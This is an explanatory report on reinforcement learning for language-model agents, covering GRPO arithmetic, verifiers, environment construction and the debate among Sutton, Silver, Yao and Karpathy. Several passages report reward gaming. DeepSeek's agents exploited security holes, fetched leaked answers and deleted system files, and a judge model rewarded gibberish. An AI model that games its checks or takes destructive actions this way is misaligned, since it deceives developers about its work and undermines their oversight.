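# Why reinforcement learning became central to language-model agents despite doubts about it

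## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to act

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does and updating it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Since late 2024, AI laboratories have relied on RL to turn such models into agents, which write code, browse the web and work through long jobs with software tools. Over the same period, prominent researchers have called RL noisy, wasteful or no path to general intelligence. Much of that argument depends on a few features of the training procedure, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

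### What each stage of training learns from

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as behaviour cloning, since it only raises the probability of what the original writers wrote. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model in the same way on example responses that people or other models produced. For an agent, an example may be a whole task from start to finish. Both stages supply a target for every token, but good examples for SFT are scarce.

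After that, the model writes responses and something else grades them. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which ones they prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a program. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook about training runs that went wrong, assigns form to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), taste to preference tuning, and judgment to RLVR.

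A program is a cruder grader than a learned model, but it is harder to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) scored mathematics by matching the final answer, added a reward for following the required format, and used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It avoided them because they had led to reward gaming in large runs, meaning that the model in training found ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

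Real pipelines skip or repeat some of these stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the first version of DeepSeek's model skipped SFT entirely, while the full version alternated between SFT and RL and used preference rewards only in the last RL phase. For later arguments, the important difference between stages is the source of the text. The model learns from existing text in pretraining and SFT, but in the RL stages it learns from grades on text it has just produced, which is called on-policy learning.

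### One task, and the words for its parts

Suppose a date-parsing function in a Python repository fails a test whenever the date is 29 February. Someone gives a language model the bug report and asks for a fix. The model has not seen the code, so it needs more than a single reply. A program around the model, the *harness*, gives it a set of tools, runs each command it writes, adds the output to its context and prompts it for the next command. A language model that works in such a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step, is an *agent*. A *turn* is one action and the response to it.

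The agent might search for the function, open the file, change a line, run the tests, find that the change broke the handling of the year 1900, change the line again and submit. The whole attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is a *rollout* (some papers say *trajectory*). The *environment* is the software in which the agent acts, including its tasks, tools and scoring. The *verifier* is whatever determines the score, in this case the test suite.

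Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this kind of job in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Each task starts from a snapshot of a real repository in an isolated sandbox. The agent can run any shell command, replace a range of lines in a file, use some search and navigation utilities, and submit, which ends the rollout. They took their tasks from a public collection of 21,336 GitHub issues, each with a known fix, a test suite and a reproducible environment, and filtered it down to 7,249. Their *base model* was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. In this report, "base model" always means the model before the RL under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned, as this one had.

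### The task written down

Golubev and colleagues treat the job as a partially observable Markov decision process. The phrase is forbidding, but the idea is ordinary. At every moment the environment has a full state (every file, every running process), and the agent never sees it. The agent sees only what its commands print. Call the bug report $o_0$, the first action $a_0$, the output of that action $o_1$, and so on. What the agent knows at step $t$ is the history $h_t$. It starts as the bug report alone, and every turn appends one action and the output that came back:

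$$h_0 = (o_0), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_t,\, o_{t+1}).$$

The model, with parameters $\theta$, is the policy $\pi_\theta$. It draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on the history, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the environment answers with an observation $o_{t+1}$. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

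$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}).$$

When the rollout $\tau$ ends, the verifier gives one reward, $R(\tau)$, which is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

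The same scheme works with very different tools. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses it for agents that work on databases and workspace files, where a program again returns 0 or 1 at the end. The scheme also allows rewards along the way. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a text adventure, in which the agent writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. Every turn can have its own reward, attached to the token that ends the action. The agent fixing the date bug, by contrast, gets no reward until the tests run on the submitted patch.

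### From a score to an update

Ordinary neural network training requires a loss that is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. A test suite produces only a pass-or-fail result, which is not differentiable. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by differentiating the probability that the model makes a given attempt, rather than the test result.

Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a rollout. The expected reward is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts, and since the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, the gradient of the whole is

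$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Now $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a long product, in which the model's probabilities for its actions alternate with the environment's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and they vanish. What is left is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

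The training algorithm samples some rollouts and makes every action in the ones that passed slightly more probable. No one has to say what the right action was or model how the environment works.

The raw estimate is very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that each attempt is weighted by how much better or worse it did than expected. The subtraction reduces the noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the terms it adds average to zero. The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm in RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward. The critic is typically about as large as the model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

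*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that needs no critic, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses their own average as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of attempt $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. Like PPO, GRPO also clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to use a single batch to move far from the model that produced the rollouts. In the original work, the rewards came from a learned reward model. Researchers later paired GRPO with a program as verifier.

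### Eight rollouts, two of which pass

Take the date bug again, and let the model attempt it eight times. Two patches pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75^2 + 6\times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero across the group. If one of the passing rollouts contains 12,000 tokens that the model wrote, all 12,000 receive +1.73, including the tokens of the first fix, which broke the year 1900. A failed rollout may have found the faulty line immediately and gone wrong only in its last edit, but the tokens from its successful search still receive −0.58. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment, and GRPO does not address it within a rollout. A later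 section considers how so little information can be enough for training.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a tidy fact about this update for rewards of 0 and 1. Setting clipping and other refinements aside, it equals the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, times the group's standard deviation. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight:

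| Rollouts that pass | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, the eight attempts either all fail or all pass. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the update. (The denominator is zero as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model has made eight full attempts, but its parameters do not change because no attempt scored better or worse than the others.

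Silent groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts per group, about one group in ten is silent at a 25% success rate, and about two in three at 5%. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. The usual remedy, which comes from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard silent groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This keeps each update useful, but the discarded attempts still use compute.

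RL of this sort therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. (The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is called pass@k, which this report later uses to measure what a model can do at all.) Golubev and colleagues had to raise their base model's success rate before starting RL. It solved only about 11% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, mostly because it formatted its commands incorrectly. They ran it ten times on each training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 rollouts whose patches passed, which raised its success rate to about 20%. Later in the RL run, they removed the tasks that the model had never solved and those it solved too often.

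They also subtract a penalty from the reward when a rollout runs past a certain number of steps. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still produce an update, if some attempts run much longer than others and so receive lower rewards. The model learns from this update to stop sooner, but not how to fix the bug.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, though the basic logic is the same either way. The division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same score, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason, but this gives less weight to hard questions with a rare success. With the division, a group with one success in eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, and without it 44%.

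### Text that the model did not write

A rollout reaches the training code as one string of tokens, in which the agent's commands alternate with file listings, error messages and test logs. The environment's terms dropped out of the gradient in the derivation above, so only tokens that the model wrote belong in the loss. The code has to exclude the rest, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, whoever wrote it. Otherwise, an advantage of +1.73 would train the model to reproduce the test log, and an advantage of −0.58 would train it to avoid text that it didn't write.

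The correction is to mask the text that the model did not write. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. The training method marks each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the search engine returned it, and computes the loss only over the tokens marked 1. The model still reads the retrieved text and bases its next action on it, but it isn't trained to predict that text. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without the mask, training effort would go into generating documents instead of learning when and how to search.

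The mask's practical benefit is less certain than the principle behind it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on a model with three billion parameters. The model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 34.53 without it, and the scores were identical on two of the seven. The gap is modest and comes from one comparison on a small model, although the reward during training also dropped substantially without the mask.

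### How this differs from training on single answers

Most early RLVR dealt with problems such as school mathematics, where the model writes one answer and a program checks it. The formulas cover that case too, with a single turn and no observation after the first. Golubev and colleagues call it the degenerate case because the environment gives no feedback before the score. In agent tasks, the model's actions determine what it reads. If it never opens the right file, it must finish the rollout without that information, however carefully it reasons about the files it did open.

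The attempts also become much longer and more expensive. *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens and could sample 64 per question. Golubev and colleagues used contexts of up to 65,000 tokens, later 131,000, with ten rollouts per task and, at first, 300 tasks per iteration. Each iteration therefore required 3,000 rollouts, each with dozens of steps in a sandbox where commands take time to run. Outside services can add to the cost. *ZeroSearch* lists a cost of $586.70 for about 64,000 Google queries, which cover about twelve hours of training.

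A score from running tests is less reliable than one from matching an answer. Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next because they call an external service or depend on rounding, so Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped the tasks whose results varied. They also found that discarding attempts that overflow the context, on the grounds that their scores are mostly noise, can make agents repeat themselves more often. The agent had often got stuck in a loop in these attempts, and once they are removed from the training data, nothing penalises the looping.

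Their run also shows that rollouts can stop being on-policy even when the model being trained generates them. Midway through, they upgraded the software that generated the rollouts, and the new version silently excluded improbable tokens when sampling. Evaluation scores rose at first, fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered once they restored plain sampling. They think performance fell because the update formula assumes that rollouts come from the model's own distribution, and the new software was sampling from a truncated version of it.

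It is less clear whether many turns alone make training unstable. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO and GRPO, which had been used for single-answer work, to four test environments. The agents often improved at first and then collapsed, with their varied reasoning shrinking to a few stock phrases. The paper concludes that single-turn methods may not transfer directly. But training also collapsed on Bandit, a gambling task with only one turn, and both algorithms trained without trouble on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model began with a fairly high reward. The Bandit model had half a billion parameters and the WebShop model three billion, so a weak starting model may explain the collapses as well as the number of turns does.

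## The case that reinforcement learning made agents work

The RL training described above is expensive and sometimes unstable, and a model learns almost nothing from tasks it never solves. AI laboratories have still used it to build their agents. Its advocates argue that imitation limits an agent to what its examples can teach, whereas RL needs only a way to check success. Code and web tasks are easy to check, and pretrained models now succeed at them often enough to learn from them.

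### What demonstrations cannot supply

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people makes a system competent at many things, but they doubt that it can make one superhuman at many important tasks. They expect the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science to run out soon, if it hasn't already. Human data also can't include a theorem that nobody has thought of. They claim that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they do not quantify the slowdown.

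An agent that learns from its own attempts produces new data as it works, and the data improve as the agent does. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that another program can check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more with feedback from the checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But formal proof is close to the best case for this method, because the checker can verify any proof without a person's help, and even AlphaProof needed human proofs to begin with.

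Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. If a person grades an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't learn a strategy that the grader undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the measured strength of a material. A test suite fits this description reasonably well, since it measures what a patch does when it runs. But they also want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, which goes well beyond today's training. The agent that fixed the date bug starts each task afresh, and its parameters stop changing when training ends.

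A more immediate problem for people who build agents is that few demonstrations exist. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web-research agent from Alibaba, points out that pretraining text is abundant while records of agents at work are scarce. It is also unclear what a good demonstration would contain. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left the company in 2024, says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that nobody knows what the best reasoning steps and recoveries from error look like for a language model, so the model has to find out what works for it. Finished work may not show recoveries either. A programmer's fix for the date bug would omit the broken handling of the year 1900 and the search for what went wrong, and an agent needs to be able to do that search.

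None of this has made imitation unnecessary in practice. The Tongyi agent first learned the general pattern of its job from SFT, and RL then raised its performance. Golubev and colleagues also fine-tuned their model before RL, but on its own rollouts that had passed the tests. This training uses the same loss function as imitating people, but a human demonstrator's ability doesn't limit what the model can learn, because a test suite selected the examples. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore applies much less to this kind of training than to copying people.

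### Where the checks come from

A resolved bug report on GitHub often comes with everything a training task needs. The report states the problem, the accepted patch solves it, and the tests included with the patch can check other solutions. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek mined millions of these report-patch pairs. After filtering them, it had an agent install the software and run the tests. It kept the resulting environment only if the accepted patch made at least one failing test pass without breaking any passing tests. This left tens of thousands of environments, in languages from Python to PHP.

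The web has no ready-made tests, so DeepSeek generated questions with answers that it could check. One agent picked an obscure entity, researched it with search tools and wrote a question and answer. Several agents with different configurations then tried to answer the question, and another agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer was right and every other answer was demonstrably wrong.

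For other kinds of task, an agent built the whole environment. In one example, a user wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that never repeats a hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a budget for the second day that depends on the price of the hotel. Finding such an itinerary means searching through a great many combinations, but a short program can check one. The agent filled a database, wrote the tools for querying it, and wrote both a solution and a function to verify solutions. It then made the task harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removed those most likely to produce silent groups. It ended up with 4,417 tasks of this general kind, in 1,827 environments, alongside a much larger number of search and coding tasks:

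| Kind of agent task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | real | synthesised |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | real | extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | extracted from existing material |
| General, such as trip planning | 4,417 | synthesised | synthesised |

Environments and tasks for training agents can be cheap to build. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a cost of about $4.10 per synthesised environment and $0.18 per task. It also ranks adding environments as a better use of a budget than adding tasks, adding rollouts or using a larger model. However, the estimates are calibrated on training runs with a four-billion-parameter model, and an environment that still challenges a leading model may cost far more.

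Running and guarding the environments takes a lot of work. DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes at once for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and its agents frequently tried to game their rewards. Some exploited newly disclosed security holes, some obtained leaked answers through the services that supply software packages, and some deleted system files and crashed the environment. This evidence suggests that Karpathy is too generous in calling verifiable rewards "non-gameable". DeepSeek now has one agent inspect each new coding environment for ways to cheat and another repair the faults. The checks are still cheap compared with paying an expert to grade every rollout, but somebody has to keep securing them as the agents improve.

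### Yao's argument about priors

Checkable tasks were available long before language-model agents worked, so they can't be the whole explanation. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, addressed this in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, claiming that RL "finally generalizes". He means that one recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, controlling a computer by mouse and keyboard, and answering questions at length. He says most researchers would have laughed at the idea a year earlier.

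Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent already knows before RL starts. Researchers spent decades on the algorithm and mostly trained agents from scratch. OpenAI's early plan was to turn the digital world into a collection of environments and then solve them with good algorithms. This produced strong results on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation or general computer use, and agents trained in one domain did not work in another. Yao thinks these agents lacked the knowledge that comes from pretraining on language.

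Pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with supervised fine-tuning and RL to play text adventures. The agent took millions of RL steps to get better at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games. He observed that a person does much better on a new game by first reasoning that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, so they should look in the locked chest. He therefore counts reasoning as one of the agent's possible actions.

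In classical RL, letting an agent choose thoughts as well as actions looks like a terrible idea. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding more and more empty boxes pushes its value towards zero. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes, since there are endlessly many of them and none directly changes the world. Yao replies that a pretrained model has come across such boxes in all kinds of other games, so opening a few prepares it to pick the box with the money in this one. He apologises for not fully making sense of this, and it is more an intuition than an argument. It does fit the problem of silent groups, because pretraining largely determines whether a model ever succeeds at a hard task.

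Yao concludes that the algorithm may be the most trivial part once the right priors are in place and reasoning is among the actions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives this some support, since it introduces no new training algorithm and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better synthetic data and environments. But because DeepSeek kept the algorithm fixed, its results could not show whether changing it would have helped. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, introduces new asynchronous algorithms for learning from long interactions and says that they contributed directly to the model's coding performance. DeepSeek also found that, in earlier models that used only some of their parameters for each token, updating the same parameters that had generated the rollout was crucial for stable RL. The basic update may be simple, but making it work at this scale is harder than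 Yao suggests.

His word "generalizes" also covers two claims. One is that the same method works in many domains if the developer trains in each of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* supports this. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in six domains, including mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search. It then trained a single model on their outputs (distillation) and continued with GRPO on reasoning, agent and general tasks together. The other claim is that training on some tasks improves performance on different ones. Xiaomi makes this claim in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where RL on coding tasks also raised scores in mathematics and general reasoning. A later section examines how far such transfer goes.

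Yao does not claim that the recipe has made agents useful everywhere. He says AI has beaten people at exams and board games, but the economy has hardly changed. He attributes this gap partly to evaluations in which an agent works alone on unrelated tasks, unlike an engineer, who gets to know a codebase over time.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Karpathy calls it the first demonstration of a model trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and says the difference became obvious with its successor, o3, in early 2025. Such models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so developers could now improve results by letting a trained model reason for longer, as well as by training it for longer.

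DeepSeek published its own recipe in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero, the version that skipped SFT, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that performance rose throughout training and that the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches. The model also wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought SFT back for the full R1.

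R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without a separate stage of training on demonstrations, but weaker evidence that RL created the ability to reason. As *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already propose plausible solutions, and RL could reinforce the good ones.

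These results were on questions with single answers, and the connection to agents came later. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews the field each year, had little use for the logic puzzles in the early demonstrations. In *2025: The year in LLMs* (Willison, 2025), he concludes that the real value of reasoning was in using tools, because a model that reasons can plan several steps, carry them out and revise the plan when it sees the results. He says coding and search were the two breakthrough uses for agents that year. This is one experienced user's judgement, and the sections on coding and search give the measurements. He also reports that every notable laboratory released at least one reasoning model in 2025.

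### What developers disclose and what outsiders infer

DeepSeek's figures show RL taking a growing but still modest share of compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites 147,000 GPU hours for the RL behind R1 and 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, which puts RL at about 5% of the total. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining. RL's share of that budget is somewhat uncertain because the report describes it once as the budget for post-training, which also includes SFT, and once as the budget for RL alone.

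DeepSeek also says that performance improved consistently with more RL. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, scores on coding benchmarks keep rising with the number of RL steps, whether the agent trains in a single harness or in several. After separate runs finish, DeepSeek merges the resulting models and starts new RL runs from the merged model. Xiaomi reports scaling up both compute and the variety of environments for MiMo-V2-Flash, and its report on a later model, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), has a chapter on scaling RL. Rising scores are evidence that more RL helped, but to find out whether RL was the best use of the compute, a developer would have to compare it with using the same amount on something else.

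Counts of environments are harder to interpret because they depend mostly on what the developer chooses to count. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions more than 1,800 environments, but that figure covers only the synthesised ones and excludes tens of thousands built from GitHub repositories.

Outsiders describe a larger shift than these disclosures can confirm. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments for the laboratories, for instance to teach models to navigate a browser or write financial models in Excel, though Patel takes this as a reason for doubt. Karpathy makes the strongest claim, attributing most of the capability progress of 2025 to RL on the grounds that models stayed about the same size while RL runs became much longer. He writes that RL gave so much capability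 per dollar that it used compute originally meant for pretraining.

Karpathy gives no figures for this, and it is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 10%, which would not displace much pretraining. Both accounts could be right if the leading American laboratories spent a much larger share on RL. DeepSeek seems to believe something similar, though it does not have access to its competitors' budgets. It argues that open models lag partly because their developers invest too little in post-training.

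The progress Karpathy describes is also hard to measure. He says he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. Nearly every benchmark is a task with an automatic check, so a laboratory can train on environments built to resemble it. Some of the gains from longer runs may therefore be skill at tasks close to the benchmarks. A later section discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of how much capability RL adds for its compute.

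## The doubts, and what each one denies

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible". He also said that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. These views are compatible because "scepticism about RL" covers several claims. Some sceptics doubt the algorithm, others doubt the language model it starts from, and others doubt that anyone can afford to scale it up or that it leads to human-level intelligence. A person can hold most of these views and still expect RL to help an agent fix bugs or search the web. The sceptics also disagree with one another, sometimes more sharply than they disagree with the laboratories.

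### One score for a whole attempt

In Karpathy's example, a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns, just as GRPO did with the date bug. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model may have worked for a minute and received only one number as feedback.

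Karpathy pointed out that people don't learn this way. They don't make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and after solving it they usually think about which parts went well and which wasted time. He said that language models had no equivalent of this review, although he had seen attempts at one in a few papers. He guessed that the field needs three to five more algorithmic advances.

All of this is true of a single attempt. Over many attempts, a useless step also appears in failures, where the update makes it less likely, so the errors tend to cancel. Karpathy himself calls the problem noise, which makes learning slow and expensive but not impossible.

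The obvious remedy is to score each step of a solution, and Patel asked why this hadn't replaced a single score at the end. Karpathy answered that nobody has a good automatic way to give partial credit. Checking a final answer takes one comparison, but judging a partial solution takes something like another language model, and training then produces bad solutions that this judge scores highly. He described a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks. Developers can train the judge to give this string a low score, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks training against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

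Karpathy dislikes the single score, and he also thinks the best-known alternative breaks down in long runs. But he likes plain imitation even less. He considers everything before RL "much worse", because a developer with a reward function no longer needs an expert to demonstrate each solution, and the model may find solutions that no person would. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reported a post on X in which he took the same mixed position. He called reward functions "super sus", yet ranked RL above supervised fine-tuning and expected its use to grow substantially. He was also hopeful about the interactive environments that agents train in, where a model acts and sees the consequences.

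Karpathy's own early work supports Yao's argument about priors. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, as part of a project called Universe. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and almost never reached a reward, so it had little to learn from. He now says the project came far too early, and that developers had to build language models first.

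In October 2025 Karpathy separately complained that agents weren't very good. While he was writing nanochat, a compact codebase of his own, they kept trying to put back a standard component that he had deliberately replaced. He thought the industry was overselling them, and for most code he preferred autocomplete. But in early 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and basically had since (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he attributed this to better models that could stay on a task for longer. In May he joined Anthropic, where his job is to use the company's Claude models to speed up pretraining research, according to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026).

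None of this answers Karpathy's criticism of the algorithm, because a wasteful method can still produce a good agent if the developer pays for enough attempts. According to a transcript posted by washi4, he again gave RL much of the credit in a 2026 talk, but added that the resulting models are best at subjects like mathematics and code, and stagnate or stay rough outside them. An AI-written summary of the talk, which Karpathy commissioned and MarketNews reposted, adds that it is not enough for a task to be checkable, and that the laboratories must also have put effort into training on it.

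### Imitation without a goal, and learning that stops

Sutton has spent his career on RL and wants much more of it, but he thinks language models are the wrong thing to apply it to. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a system learns by doing something, seeing what happens, and comparing the result with what it predicted or wanted. Pretraining, in his view, only gives a language model examples of what a person wrote in a given situation. Nothing in the procedure defines the right thing to write, so nothing can show that the model was wrong.

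Sutton therefore denies that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge. He considers a prior to be an early guess about some truth, which later experience can confirm or correct, so there can be no prior without a definition of what is true. He thus rejects the first step of Yao's argument. When Patel put nearly the same argument to him, Sutton said he didn't think it was a good perspective.

Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different from the physical world, where a system has to learn what its actions lead to. In mathematics, he said, it can compute the consequences of an assumption, and somebody gives it the goal of finding a proof.

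He didn't say where repairing software belongs, and it fits neither description well. A test suite provides the definition of success that he says language models lack, and the agent's commands have real effects that it then reads about. His complaint about goals is therefore much stronger against pretraining and imitation than against the RL stage. But one detail of that stage supports what he told Patel, that language models learn what to say and do not learn "what the world will give them in response to what they do". RL masks text that the model did not write, so it never directly trains an agent to predict what a command will print. The agent may still have picked some of this up from the logs and error messages in its pretraining text.

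Sutton's historical argument comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which claims that methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Language models are hard to classify this way because they use enormous amounts of computation to absorb human knowledge. As in his essay with Silver, Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. He grants that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but says it has always turned out to be one. His explanation, which he admits is speculative, is that researchers get attached to the knowledge they started from.

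In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replies that researchers at the leading laboratories treat Sutton's essay almost as scripture and assume that language models pass its test. He also rejects Sutton's comparison with animals, which Sutton says learn by trial and error and never by imitation. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Developers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gets a model to the point where RL can start.

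By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and he sounded friendlier toward language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both of them, he calls the models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, and estimates that this skill makes up 20 to 25% of intelligence. He also says prior knowledge and learning should work together. But his main objection is still that a model's weights stay fixed after training, however many people it talks to. He finds it bizarre that anyone expects expertise from something that no longer learns. He dislikes the term continual learning, the usual name for improving from experience after deployment, because he thinks all learning is continual.

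Javed concedes more. He accepts post-training and any amount of pretraining, and objects only that learning stops afterwards. He doesn't think a laboratory could fix this by switching learning back on in its current model, because updating a model on one new example at a time damages what it has already learned. He expects the solution to involve training a new model from scratch with algorithms that also learn how to learn. He accepts that the code editor Cursor already updates its autocomplete model on batches of data from its users, but considers this inefficient because one person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

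Sutton and Javed also criticize synthetic data, which is closer to how laboratories train agents now. Sutton calls it "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complicated than any program that imitates it. Javed argues that people still have to decide what to simulate. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, for example, experts must first work out what the right data look like. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving companies that train largely in simulation, Javed answered that their engineers keep finding mismatches between the simulator and real roads and fixing them by hand.

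This worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's synthetic trip planner, whose database contains only the hotels and prices that another agent entered. It matters less for coding, where the sandbox contains the actual repository.

### Acting without predicting the consequences

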